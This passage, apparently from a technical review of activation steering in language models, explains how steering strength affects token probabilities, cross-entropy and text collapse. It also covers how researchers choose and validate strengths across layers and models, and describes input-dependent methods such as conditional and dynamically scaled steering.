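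The rule follows from how the model computes its scores, which are log probabilities plus a constant. The steering vector is a difference of average activations, so multiplying it by W gives a difference of average scores, which equals M(z) apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. M(z) is the same for every prompt, so this is the special case in which a fixed token bias could replace steering.

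### What the model predicts

Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and M values of 2, 1 and 0. A and B belong to the target concept. At α = 1, the rule multiplies the three probabilities by e², e and 1, which gives 0.739, 0.815 and 0.6. Dividing each by their sum, 2.154, gives new probabilities of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28.

| α | A | B | C | A and B together | Rise in cross-entropy | Estimate, 0.225α² |
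|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.268 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.113 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.349 | 2.025 |

B becomes more likely at first and then less likely. A token's probability rises while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so this average keeps rising. It starts at 0.5 and passes B's M of 1 at α = 0.90, so B's probability peaks there.

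Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens have a single peak of this kind, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, such as A, whose probability only rises, and those with the lowest M, such as C, whose probability only falls. The strength at which a token peaks depends on the prompt. If another prompt gives A, B and C starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, B peaks at α = 2.25.

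The target concept as a whole has no peak. In the example, its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.99 between α = 0 and α = 3. At α = −3 it is 0.02, so the full curve is S-shaped. If P is the concept's probability, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = r + ν(α)

where r is the value without steering. The slope of ν is the average M of the target tokens minus the average M of the rest. The first average is always positive and the second never is, so the curve never turns down.

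Other concepts can gain probability at first, but most of them fall to zero as the strength keeps rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that these concepts return to their unsteered level, but this doesn't match their own formula. Park and colleagues had earlier predicted that the probabilities of other concepts would stay constant, but they assumed that concept directions are at right angles to each other.

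Cross-entropy, the measure of prediction error, grows with the square of the strength near zero:

rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

Var(M) is the variance of M, weighted by the unsteered probabilities and averaged over contexts. In the example, the average of M² is 0.7 and the square of the average M is 0.25, so the variance is 0.45. This gives the estimate of 0.225α² in the table. The exact rise at α = 1 is log 2.154 − 0.5, or 0.268.

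The formula has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so a small step in either direction raises it very little. At α = 0.1, steering raises the target concept's probability from 0.40 to 0.43 and cross-entropy by only 0.0023. Raising α to 1 makes the gain in probability about ten times as large and the increase in cross-entropy 116 times as large.

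The square law applies only when α is near zero. At α = 10 it would give a rise in cross-entropy of 22.5, but the exact rise is 12.7, because the simplified model's cross-entropy eventually grows linearly with α.

Real models behave differently at high strengths because they rescale the residual stream. The prompt eventually stops affecting the output, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for full transformers. The model then makes the same prediction for every prompt, so cross-entropy levels off.

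### Checks on eleven models

The eleven models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, and included versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built vectors for 12 concepts, such as joy, evil, medicine and sycophancy, usually from 500 generated texts on each side.

To check whether the probabilities of single tokens rise and fall, they tracked the eight most probable tokens at α = 200. Most rose and then fell, while a few rose throughout. Many were clearly related to the concept, such as "laughter" and "ecstatic" for joy, or "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for medicine. The pattern held with only ten texts on each side.

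The simplified model was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate the output. These were the tokens with extreme values of M when the team steered the last layer, but generally not when they steered a middle one. R(α) probably explains the difference, because the layers after the edit change which tokens the vector makes more likely. An operator who steers a middle layer therefore can't identify the dominant tokens from M alone.

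The predictions about cross-entropy were the most accurate. Cross-entropy formed a U shape around α = 0 in every model and levelled off at large strengths in both directions. MMLU scores also fell as the strength of the "evil" vector increased. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always hurts overall performance. This conclusion applies to average predictions on general text and doesn't rule out gains on a particular task.

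The S-shaped curve was the least reliable prediction, which the paper calls "more often true than false". For each strength, the team generated 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether each one contained the concept. The curves were erratic when the team steered early layers, less consistent for Llama 2, and less clean for difficult concepts such as lying. In some cases, a punctuation mark became the most probable token over a range of strengths and the text degenerated.

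In one deviation from the pattern, the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again as the team steered the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 more strongly towards it. The first rise occurred mainly because the judge wrongly counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions with examples removed most of that rise.

The original instructions told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. The S-shaped curve therefore shows only whether the concept appears, and a model that produced nothing but "evil" words would be at the top of it.

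### How the text breaks down

A steered model's answer can be unusable as a whole even when each next token fits the target concept. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies such failures in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers used CAA to steer the model on seven behaviours relevant to alignment and let it write freely. They distinguish repetition collapse, in which the model repeats itself, from truncation collapse, in which the answer breaks off, and set quantitative criteria for each.

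In *Agent MechSuits* (2026), a judge model flags a repetition loop when an AI agent repeats the same sentence or phrase at least three times, nearly word for word. It flags a truncation when the output stops mid-sentence and no later step produces a complete sentence. Contradictions and other incoherent text don't count as either.

*Steering Under Compression* (2026) detects failures without a judge. An answer fails if the model doesn't produce its end-of-text token within 2,048 tokens, if a program finds the same sequence of words several times in a row, or if a repetition ratio exceeds 0.5. The researchers exclude failed answers when they measure reasoning length, and report the failure rate separately. Steering towards longer reasoning can cause loops, and a loop that ran to the limit would otherwise be counted as a successful increase in reasoning length.

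Repetition and truncation may have a common cause. A model ends an answer by producing the end-of-text token, so a steering vector can prolong the answer by making this token less likely, or cut it short by making the token more likely.

Strong steering can also damage content in ways that neither criterion detects. When Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries, high strengths consistently led to invented facts as well as repetition.

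### Why collapse comes suddenly

The ICML study found that collapse sets in abruptly under certain conditions. *Genesis Steering* (2026) shows how narrow the transition can be. The table gives its results for one vector, which the researchers applied with negative strengths.

| α | Answers with the target behaviour | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0% |
| −4 | 34% | 0% |
| −6 | 67% | 0% |
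| −8 | 87% | 14% |
| −10 | 65% | 87% |
| −12 | 16% | 100% |

Stronger steering seems not to harm the output up to a strength of −6, but at −10 most answers are unusable. Two vectors built from random draws of the data gave nearly the same results, with 20% and 32% degenerate answers at −8 and more than 80% at −10.

At −10, the two percentages add up to 152%, so at least 52% of the answers were degenerate and still showed the target behaviour. An operator who looked only at the first column would see a moderate decline. That decline also does not fit the simplified model, in which the target concept never becomes less likely.

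In the simplified model, the odds between two tokens change exponentially with α, which may be one reason for the sudden onset. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1% at α = 0 and its M is 3 points above that of every other token. Its probability rises to 2% at α = 1, 29% at α = 2 and 89% at α = 3.

The length of the answer makes the transition sharper still. The model reads each token it has written before producing the next, so repeating a phrase can make further repetition more likely. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a loop that the model never leaves, 97% of 300-token answers avoid such a loop, compared with only 5% if the chance is one in 100.

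*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma and Llama models towards using analogies. Above α = 2, the models often repeated the word "Imagine" endlessly. The paper traced this collapse to part of the steering vector, which lay along the direction that directly raises that token's score. Removing that part, along with the parts for similar tokens, shortened the vector by only 1–5%, and the steering still worked, but occurrences of "Imagine" fell by 92% in the Gemma model and 75% in the Llama model.

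*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) supports a more general version of this finding. The researchers measured how sharply a model's behaviour responds to changes in the steering vector along each direction. A small fraction of directions within CAA vectors caused most of the misbehaviour in generated text. Removing them hardly changed the vector's length or direction in any single forward pass, which suggests that the damage builds up over many tokens.

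A single dominant token can't explain every loop. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that steering late layers strongly enough from one language to another caused some kind of failure in all 20 combinations of model and direction tested. Repetition rose sharply, and in 19 combinations entropy fell, meaning that the model spread its probability less widely over different tokens. When steered from Chinese to English, Qwen 3.5-2B repeated itself and concentrated its probability on very few tokens. In the other direction, it could become highly repetitive without the same loss of entropy, so the loop probably involved more than one token.

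### Why one direction fails before the other

The ICML study also found that the risk of collapse differs between behaviours, and between steering towards a behaviour and away from it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested CAA on four models and seven behaviours and similarly found that the usable range depended on the model, behaviour, direction and layer. Control experiments indicated that the effects came from the learned directions and not from disturbing the activations in general.

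*Model vs. User* (2026) gives an example from long conversations in which researchers steered models between opposing values. When they used CAA to steer a Qwen model towards security and away from self-direction, its repetition score rose from 0.09 to about 0.7. When they steered it in the opposite direction, the score stayed at its normal level. Steering towards power and away from universalism also increased repetition, with scores of 0.33 to 0.46, but steering the other way did not.

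The two directions use the same vector with opposite signs, but their effects are asymmetric, partly because the unsteered model rarely starts halfway between the two extremes. In the worked example, C starts at a probability of 0.6 and reaches 0.83 at α = −1, while A starts at 0.1 and only becomes equally dominant at about α = 3. The tokens at the two extremes also differ, and some may lead into loops more easily than others. Operators therefore have to test positive and negative strengths separately.

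### Is strength the same as intensity?

It is natural to read α as the intensity of a concept, so that a longer vector means more of the same thing. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, called this idea "intensity as scaling" in 2024. Under this idea, a model should represent Monday with a shorter vector when a text only hints that today is Monday than when it says so outright. Olah paired it with "composition as addition", the idea that a model represents two features together as the sum of their vectors.

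Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed a counterexample to each idea. He trained his vectors by gradient descent rather than averaging activations. Gradient descent adjusts a vector in small steps, here to make the desired answers more likely. He also penalized changes to the model's other predictions, which limited unwanted effects.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v₁ together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v₁ steered the model for one task, α₂v₁ for a second, and so on, and each strength affected only its own task. One task was to write with negative sentiment in response to prompts such as a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. The four added vectors had the same direction, so only their length determined which task the model performed.

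A few neurons are enough to respond to a particular length. If a is the length of the added vector, a later layer could compute

max(0, a − 1) − 2 · max(0, a − 2) + max(0, a − 3)

This combination is 0 up to a length of 1, rises to 1 at a length of 2, and is 0 again from 3 upwards. Four such combinations, centred on different lengths, could each switch on a different task. This shows how the result is possible, though the trained vector may work differently.

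In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task. When he added both, the model performed a third task unrelated to the first two.

Hewitt concludes that researchers shouldn't build their intuitions around either of Olah's principles. He accepts that steering by addition works well and that some directions may be truly linear. But he objects to relying on linearity where safety is at stake, and recommends strong evaluations instead.

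Hewitt anticipates the objection that these vectors are unnatural, because training searched for vectors with strange properties and they may not correspond to anything the model uses when it processes ordinary text. He disagrees that SAE features or differences of means are any more natural. He argues that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He allows that a precise definition of naturalness that excludes his examples may exist, and invites anyone who considers the distinction essential to provide one.

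The objection is stronger against the second experiment, because perfectly linear features could produce the same result. Suppose a model has three such features, and each affects the answer only when its reading exceeds 2.5. The vector (3, −3, 2) activates the first feature, and (−3, 3, 2) activates the second. Their sum is (0, 0, 4), which activates only the third. Adding the vectors doesn't combine their effects as an operator would expect, even though the features themselves add exactly.

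A threshold can't explain the first experiment in the same way, since a reading that exceeds 2.5 at one length also exceeds it at every greater length. Competition between tokens could produce a mild version of the effect. In the worked example, C is the most probable token at α = 0, B at α = 1 and A at α = 2. But A and B belong to the same concept, whereas Hewitt switched between distinct tasks.

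Both experiments show that such vectors exist, but not that operators are likely to build one by accident. Ong and colleagues' results for ordinary difference-of-means vectors are more reassuring, as they found a nearly straight-line relationship between strength and behaviour. Small departures still occur, such as when the "evil" vector first brought out words like "cold" and "sad" in Gemma.

The same strength can also affect different texts differently. To explain this, Gao (2026) proposes an alternative to the linear hypothesis. Each text has a central axis along which the concept changes, surrounded by a flat disk of other directions, and the model is sensitive only in some sectors of that disk. Under this proposal, the same push could have a large effect on one prompt and a small one on another, even if their residual stream vectors had the same norm.

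## How is a strength chosen, and does the choice hold?

Operators can seldom copy a strength from a paper, because the lengths of the steering vector and the residual stream vary with the model and the layer. The best strength also depends on the concept and the prompt. Operators therefore try many strengths, score the answers and keep the strength that scores best. They then have to test whether it still works on examples they didn't use to choose it.

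### Measuring strength against the stream

Raj accounts for both lengths with a formula for relative strength:

η = |α| · m / r

Here m is the steering vector's length and r is the average length of the unsteered residual stream at the chosen layer. If m is 8 and α is 1, the added vector is 20% as long as the stream at a layer where r is 40, but less than 7% as long at a layer where r is 120. To keep η at 0.2 at the second layer, the operator needs α = ηr/m = 3.

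*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a vision-language model with emotions such as fear and studies how it assesses hazards. At layers 22 to 24, the stream's average length is about 244 to 391, while the difference-of-means vectors are only 33 to 59 long, so α = 1 gives an η of about 0.14. The researchers decided against measuring α in units of the stream's length because α = 1 would then have added a vector about seven times as long as any contrast in their data, and they expected this to make the text incoherent.

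Because r is an average, the same vector is twice as large relative to the stream for a token whose stream has half the usual norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* avoids this by scaling the vector to each token's own stream. Some of the methods it compares don't add a vector. Angular Steering, for example, rotates the stream, so its strength is an angle and has no directly comparable η.

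Equal relative strengths can have very different effects. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), researchers steered a 2-billion-parameter model with SAE features and multiplied each strength by the length of the stream at the target layer. That length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the stream and the added vectors were both 2.5 times as long at layer 24, and η was the same at both layers. The text became incoherent at layer 24, which the researchers attribute to the longer vectors, even though the stream was longer by the same factor. In a 9-billion-parameter model, the same range of strengths was too weak for most features at a late layer.

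One possible reason is that η doesn't depend on direction. Suppose the stream normally varies by about 10 units along one direction and 0.5 along another. Adding 8 units is an ordinary change along the first and 16 times the usual variation along the second, but η is the same in both cases. Relative strength is a good way to choose which values to try at a new layer, but the operator still has to test those values.

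### How the usable range moves

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, mapped the usable range of strengths for 150 concepts on three open models with up to about 3 billion parameters. They tested every concept on the same 50 prompts with two kinds of steering vector, one at 45 strengths and the other at 18, which produced 1.4 million answers. A judge model labelled each answer as missing the concept, successfully steered, or incoherent. Its labels matched well with those of three people who checked 600 answers.

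As the strength rose, fewer answers lacked the concept but more were incoherent, so the success rate rose and then fell. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts, in both position and width. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the model from leaving out the concept to writing nonsense, while for others the change was gradual. The prompt also mattered, though less. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also conclude from their theory that the best strength depends on the prompt. Some methods now adjust the strength automatically for each input.

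Steering succeeded in 11–23% of all steered answers, depending on the model and the type of vector. These figures include strengths that were far too low or too high, so they understate the success rate at a well-chosen strength. Steering for surface features such as emojis or capital letters succeeded in 7–15% of answers, compared with 13–30% for behaviours such as asking a clarifying question.

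The type of vector affected α even more. Besides difference of means, Fan and colleagues used probe vectors, which are the weights of a classifier trained to tell activations with the concept from activations without it. On the Qwen and Gemma models, a probe vector needed about 20 times the α of a difference-of-means vector for a similar effect. On the Llama model, probe vectors needed less than a twentieth of the α they needed on the other two.

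Probe vectors are hard to compare across models because their length doesn't scale with that of the activations. Suppose one model's activations are the same as another's but twice as large. Its difference-of-means vector is also twice as long, so the same α gives the same η. A probe, however, gives the same output with weights half as large. Its vector is therefore half as long while the activations are twice as long, so the same α gives a quarter of the η.

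In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B at strengths from 1 to 20. The target behaviour usually peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A few behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering. Imitations of public figures did worst, and their quality fell early.

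The ranking of the other behaviours is less certain. In the sweep of strengths, personas such as pirates peaked higher than personality traits, but in the paper's final comparison, personality traits averaged 90.8 out of 100 and personas 67.1. Bas and Novak steered only layer 15, so some behaviours may have done poorly because a different layer would have suited them better.

Researchers looked for a way to predict steering success from the vector and didn't find one. The distance between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well steering worked (r = −0.045). Using more examples did help. For a vegan persona, steering with vectors from small data sets worked best at low strengths, while steering with vectors from larger ones kept improving as the strength rose. This would be expected if noise in the vector causes part of the damage. Four times as many examples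 halve the random part of an average, so the operator can double the strength α before adding as much noise as before.

### Scoring a sweep

Operators usually choose a strength with a sweep, in which they generate answers at several strengths, score them and pick the strength with the best score. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, defined as multiples of the concept's maximum activation. For each concept, they used five instructions to choose the strength and another five to measure its performance. The separate test matters because the best of 14 noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. With five answers, changing one answer's score from 0 to 2 raises the average by 0.4.

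AxBench ranks strengths by their overall score, the harmonic mean of their concept, instruction-following and fluency scores. This hypothetical sweep shows how using that score changes which strength is chosen.

| Strength | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| High | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.34 |

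The ordinary average would select the unsteered model, because two perfect scores outweigh the missing concept. The harmonic mean selects the moderate strength. If H is the harmonic mean of three scores and x is one of them, a small rise in x raises H by

(H/x)² / 3

times as much. A small gain in a score of 0.5 therefore counts 16 times as much as the same gain in a score of 2, and an operator can't make up for a bad score by improving a good one.

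*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses strengths from 0.4 to 60 for SAE features and from 10 to 800 for its own directions, because the two have different natural scales. Its directions averaged 0.78 on the concept score but only 0.20 on the combined score. They were most useful at strengths of 25 to 100. From 200 upwards, fluency and instruction-following collapsed, so any further gain in the concept score no longer improved the combined score.

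An operator can instead set a minimum quality and find the strongest steering that meets it. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this with a binary search over α from 0 to 10. Each step tests the midpoint of the range, then keeps the upper half if the answers are more coherent than the target and the lower half otherwise. Ten steps narrow the range to less than 0.01. The paper then estimates the trait score at the target coherence from the nearest results on either side. For example, if the trait score is 60 at a coherence of 82 and 70 at a coherence of 78, the estimate at 80 is 65. This lets researchers compare methods at equal quality, but the search relies on coherence falling steadily as α rises, and a noisy score could make it keep the wrong half.

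### Recreating Golden Gate Claude with the Eiffel Tower

An open-source project that tried to recreate Golden Gate Claude ran a sweep of steering strengths on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15. In early trials, when asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at strength 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When the prompt asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 made the model clearly mention the tower.

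Anthropic's setting of ten times the feature's normal maximum would almost certainly have been too strong for the Eiffel Tower feature. That feature's maximum was 4.77, so the setting would have given a strength of about 48, and almost anything above 20 already produced gibberish. The residual stream at that layer had a length of only about 15, so 48 is a relative strength of about 3.2.

The project then ran a sweep with 50 prompts, using AxBench's three scores and a newer judge model. It also measured how often the model repeated three-word sequences, how improbable the text was under the unsteered model, and whether the word "Eiffel" appeared. At low strengths nothing changed. As the strength approached half the length of the residual stream vector (an η of about 0.5), the concept began to appear, but fluency and instruction-following fell abruptly. At higher strengths the concept disappeared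 too, and the model wrote strings of the letter E.

The best strength lay in a narrow range between these two failures. It scored about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for instruction-following and 1.0 for fluency, and the harmonic mean averaged about 0.45. Even with 50 prompts per strength, the curve was very noisy because the same strength worked on some prompts and failed completely on others.

On 400 new prompts the average harmonic mean was 0.44, so the choice held up on average. But at least 56% of the answers scored 0 on at least one of the three criteria, because the project calculated the harmonic mean separately for each answer, and with whole-number scores from 0 to 2, the lowest value above 0 is 1. These zeros aren't apparent from the average scores on the three criteria (1.03, 1.35 and 0.78), which have a harmonic mean of 1.00.

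### Searching over layers as well

The best strength depends on the layer, so a full search has to cover both. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that many concepts that seem impossible to steer only need a better search. Most studies use the same one or few layers and strengths for every concept, so a vector may fail because the settings that work for it were not tried. They searched for the best settings for 20 concepts on three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Some concepts worked well over a wide range of layers and strengths, while others worked well only in a narrow range, where a small change in either made steering much less effective.

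Each search ran 50 trials. For each trial, an algorithm used earlier results to choose a layer and one of nine strengths from 0.5 to 4.5, with all layers available. Each trial produced 100 answers, so one search produced 5,000, and a judge model scored each answer for concept and coherence. On average, the search needed 13.7 trials to get within 5% of its best result.

To reduce the number of trials, the team reused the activations it had collected to build the vectors. For each layer, it took the differences between positive and negative examples at the last token of the prompt and calculated the average cosine between them. A high average means that the differences point in similar directions. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest averages cut the mean number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2, with almost no change in the best result. However, the restriction noticeably hurt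 steering in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points out of 100 in the worst case. The saving is also harder to achieve in practice than to measure afterwards, because an operator doesn't know what the best result is until the search has finished.

Some concepts remain hard to steer even with a better search. For these, the examples give a consistent direction within each question, but that direction changes from one question to the next, so a single vector is a compromise. They took longer to tune and scored lower even at their best settings.

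*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) also selects layers from activations, using the discriminability index d′, which measures how far apart two groups are relative to their spread. In multiple-choice tests, steering at the layers with the highest d′ gave most of the improvement possible at the best layer, with much less computation. This also worked for free-form answers, though how well depended on the token position used to build the vector.

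SteerBoost, a system by Fan and colleagues, reduces the computation needed to test strengths. It generates only the first six tokens at each strength and compares the activations with and without steering. A classifier then predicts whether the full answer will lack the concept, succeed or be incoherent. Testing 45 strengths this way takes 270 tokens, about the length of one full answer. The system then generates full answers at up to 20 of the most promising strengths, stopping when the judge accepts one. It found a working strength about 98% as often as trying all 45, with about 11% of the generated tokens.

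The classifier identified most answers that would become incoherent, but it misclassified 20–37% of the successful ones as lacking the concept. SteerBoost finds a strength for one prompt at a time and needs a judge to confirm each success. An operator who wants a fixed setting for a product has to choose one strength before seeing the prompts it will be used on.

The choice of judge can also change the result. Robertson and colleagues had three judge models score the same answers for 20 concepts. The best-scoring setting was the same under all three judges for only nine concepts, the same under two of them for seven, and different under each for the other four. The judges' average concept scores ranged from 40 to 59 out of 100. Their scores at the chosen settings were still closely correlated, so several settings may often work about equally well.

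How the scores are combined also matters. In their main searches, Robertson and colleagues use an ordinary average of the concept and coherence scores, each out of 100, so a perfectly coherent answer without the concept gets 50, as does gibberish full of the concept. AxBench's harmonic mean would give both 0.

### Does the chosen strength hold up?

Raj ran the most careful test of whether a chosen strength works on new data. He used CAA to steer each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (two Llama, one Mistral and one Qwen) towards and away from seven behaviours, which gave 56 cases. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction, survival instinct, preference for short-term rewards, and coordination with other AIs.

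Raj divided the questions about each behaviour into three sets, one to build the vector, one to choose the settings and one for the final test. To choose a layer, he tried every layer at strengths of −1 and 1, then tested nine neighbouring layers at nine strengths from −2 to 2. He scored each setting by the probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, out of two possible answers. The best layers were 11 to 16 in the three models with 32 layers, and 17 to 19 in Qwen, which has 28.

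With the layer fixed, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without reducing general ability too much. He measured ability with MMLU, a science test called ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text. A strength was acceptable only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the permitted loss on all three tests. He used limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. If no strength was both useful and acceptable, he left the model unsteered.

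He then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions about behaviour and ability. A setting held up if the change in behaviour was still statistically reliable and the results of all three ability tests stayed within the limit.

| Permitted loss | Cases with steering | Held up on new data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

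With the 1-point limit, 32 of the 56 cases ended with no steering. Of the other 24, 23 still changed the behaviour reliably, but only nine stayed within the limit on ability. With the 3-point limit, 48 of 55 kept the change in behaviour and 44 passed the ability tests. Across all the settings chosen, steering raised the probability of the desired answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the selection data and 12.4 on the new data.

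The results for the 1-point limit look worse than they may be. Suppose steering changes the correctness of a share d of a benchmark's answers, with as many gains as losses, so that it does no overall harm. With n questions, the lower end of the confidence interval is about

−1.96 · √(d/n)

With the 1,500 MMLU questions Raj used, this stays within 1 point only if d is below about 4%, but within 3 points for d up to 35%. A harmless vector could easily fail the 1-point test because the sample is too small, and it has to pass on three benchmarks and then again on new questions. Raj acknowledges that the low figure may reflect this uncertainty as well as lost ability. He also tested strengths in steps of 0.5, so some cases may have stayed unsteered because 0.5 was too strong and he didn't try anything weaker.

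The results also differed by model. With the 1-point limit, four of Mistral's five steered cases held up and none of Llama 2's three did. With the 3-point limit, Mistral had the lowest share that held up, at 8 of 14, and Qwen the highest, at 12 of 14. Raj also chose each layer only for its effect on behaviour, so another layer might have offered a better balance between that effect and the model's ability.

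### Abilities outside the selection tests

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on two measures he had not used in the selection. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell by 10.2 percentage points, more than three times the loss he had allowed on the other benchmarks.

Only 14 of the 56 individual falls on GSM8K were statistically reliable. Raj used 64 questions, so each answer changes the score by 1.6 points. If steering changed the correctness of 15% of the answers, a net fall of more than 9 points could still be due to chance. The average is better evidence of a real loss, although all the cases used the same 64 questions. A loss is also plausible because errors can build up over the written steps of a GSM8K solution. The single-token reasoning tests of Siu and colleagues couldn't show this effect.

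Damage tended to increase with relative strength, η, which had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the rise in perplexity and 0.57 with the drop in GSM8K performance. An operator choosing between two settings with similar effects on behaviour therefore has good reason to pick the one with the smaller η.

The changes in behaviour carried over to new kinds of question, but often more weakly. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-technology research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. Sycophancy moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, reliably in nine. Where steering had worked on the original subject, typically a little under half of the effect carried over to the new one. The hallucination vectors transferred better, reliably changing answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, in seven of eight cases.

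Free-form answers were the hardest test. Raj gave each model 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. A judge model then rated the behaviour from 0 to 4 without being told which answers came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering away from refusal reduced it, but steering towards refusal didn't increase it. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered. He didn't check the judge's ratings against human ones, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

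These averages leave out the worst failures, because Raj excluded the prompts that Llama 3.1 didn't finish answering within 4,096 tokens. He excluded 7 of 24 prompts when he steered the model away from refusal and 5 of 24 when he steered it towards hallucination. Both settings had met the 3-point limit when he chose them, but multiple-choice tests can't detect whether a model fails to stop writing.

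*Sweep Less, Steer More* found a similar gap between test formats. In multiple-choice tests, activations predicted which individual examples steering would change, but they did not for free-form answers. The paper recommends that any steering method developed on multiple-choice questions also be tested on free-form text.

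## Can the side effects and the tuning be reduced?

Even a well-chosen strength applies to every prompt, including the many that don't need steering. Most of the recent remedies therefore make the added vector depend on the input. Others change how steering moves the residual stream, or train the model so that steering disrupts it less.

### Steering only when it is needed

Conditional activation steering (CAST), a method by Lee and colleagues, uses one vector to steer and another to decide when. In its original use, the steering vector r makes the model refuse, and the condition vector c detects prompts that it should refuse. In *PatchBench* (2026), which tests CAST against three other methods, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues write the operation as

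h ← h + α · 1[sim(h, proj_c h) > θ] · r

The term 1[…] is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The model evaluates it at one layer and adds r at later layers. The projection proj_c h is the part of h along c, and sim is the cosine between that part and h. If c has length 1, this cosine equals |c · h| / ‖h‖.

Suppose c is (1, 0) and the threshold θ is 0.5. A stream of (3, 4) scores 0.6 and gets the full vector, while (2, 4) scores 0.45 and gets no vector. A stream of (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, although it points away from c, because the formula drops the sign.

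CAST needs more data and more settings than plain steering. Canesse and colleagues built c from 1,500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts per model. They then searched for the best layer and for the best threshold in steps of 0.001, and determined whether the score should lie above or below that threshold. The operator still has to choose α, and the team's choices ranged from 0.25 for a Mistral model to 550 for a Gemma model.

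In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2026), Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues replace the on-off switch with a gradual one. A small classifier at each layer calculates a number g between 0 and 1 for each token:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

h ← (1 − g)h + g · T(h)

T stands for any steering method. If T adds αv, the second line becomes h + gαv, so g scales the strength. If α = 2, the strength is 1.9 for a token with g = 0.95 and 0.1 for a token with g = 0.05.

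The method requires little extra data. To reduce toxic language, the team used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences to build the vector, and 32 more non-toxic sentences as controls. They trained the classifier to separate the toxic sentences from the controls, using the average activations of each sentence because nobody had labelled which words made it toxic. With thousands of activations and only 64 examples, a classifier can separate the groups by chance, so the team first reduced the activations to five dimensions. Running the classifier adds almost no computation.

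The table shows the lowest toxicity each method reached with a perplexity increase of at most 5% and a relative fall in MMLU of at most 3%.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| CAA at every token | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with dynamic scaling | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

Dynamic scaling improved CAA on all three models because it allowed stronger steering for a similar loss of general ability. CAST did much worse than plain CAA on Gemma. Gemma's MMLU score was 53.07% with CAST and 53.08% without steering, so CAST may have left steering off too often.

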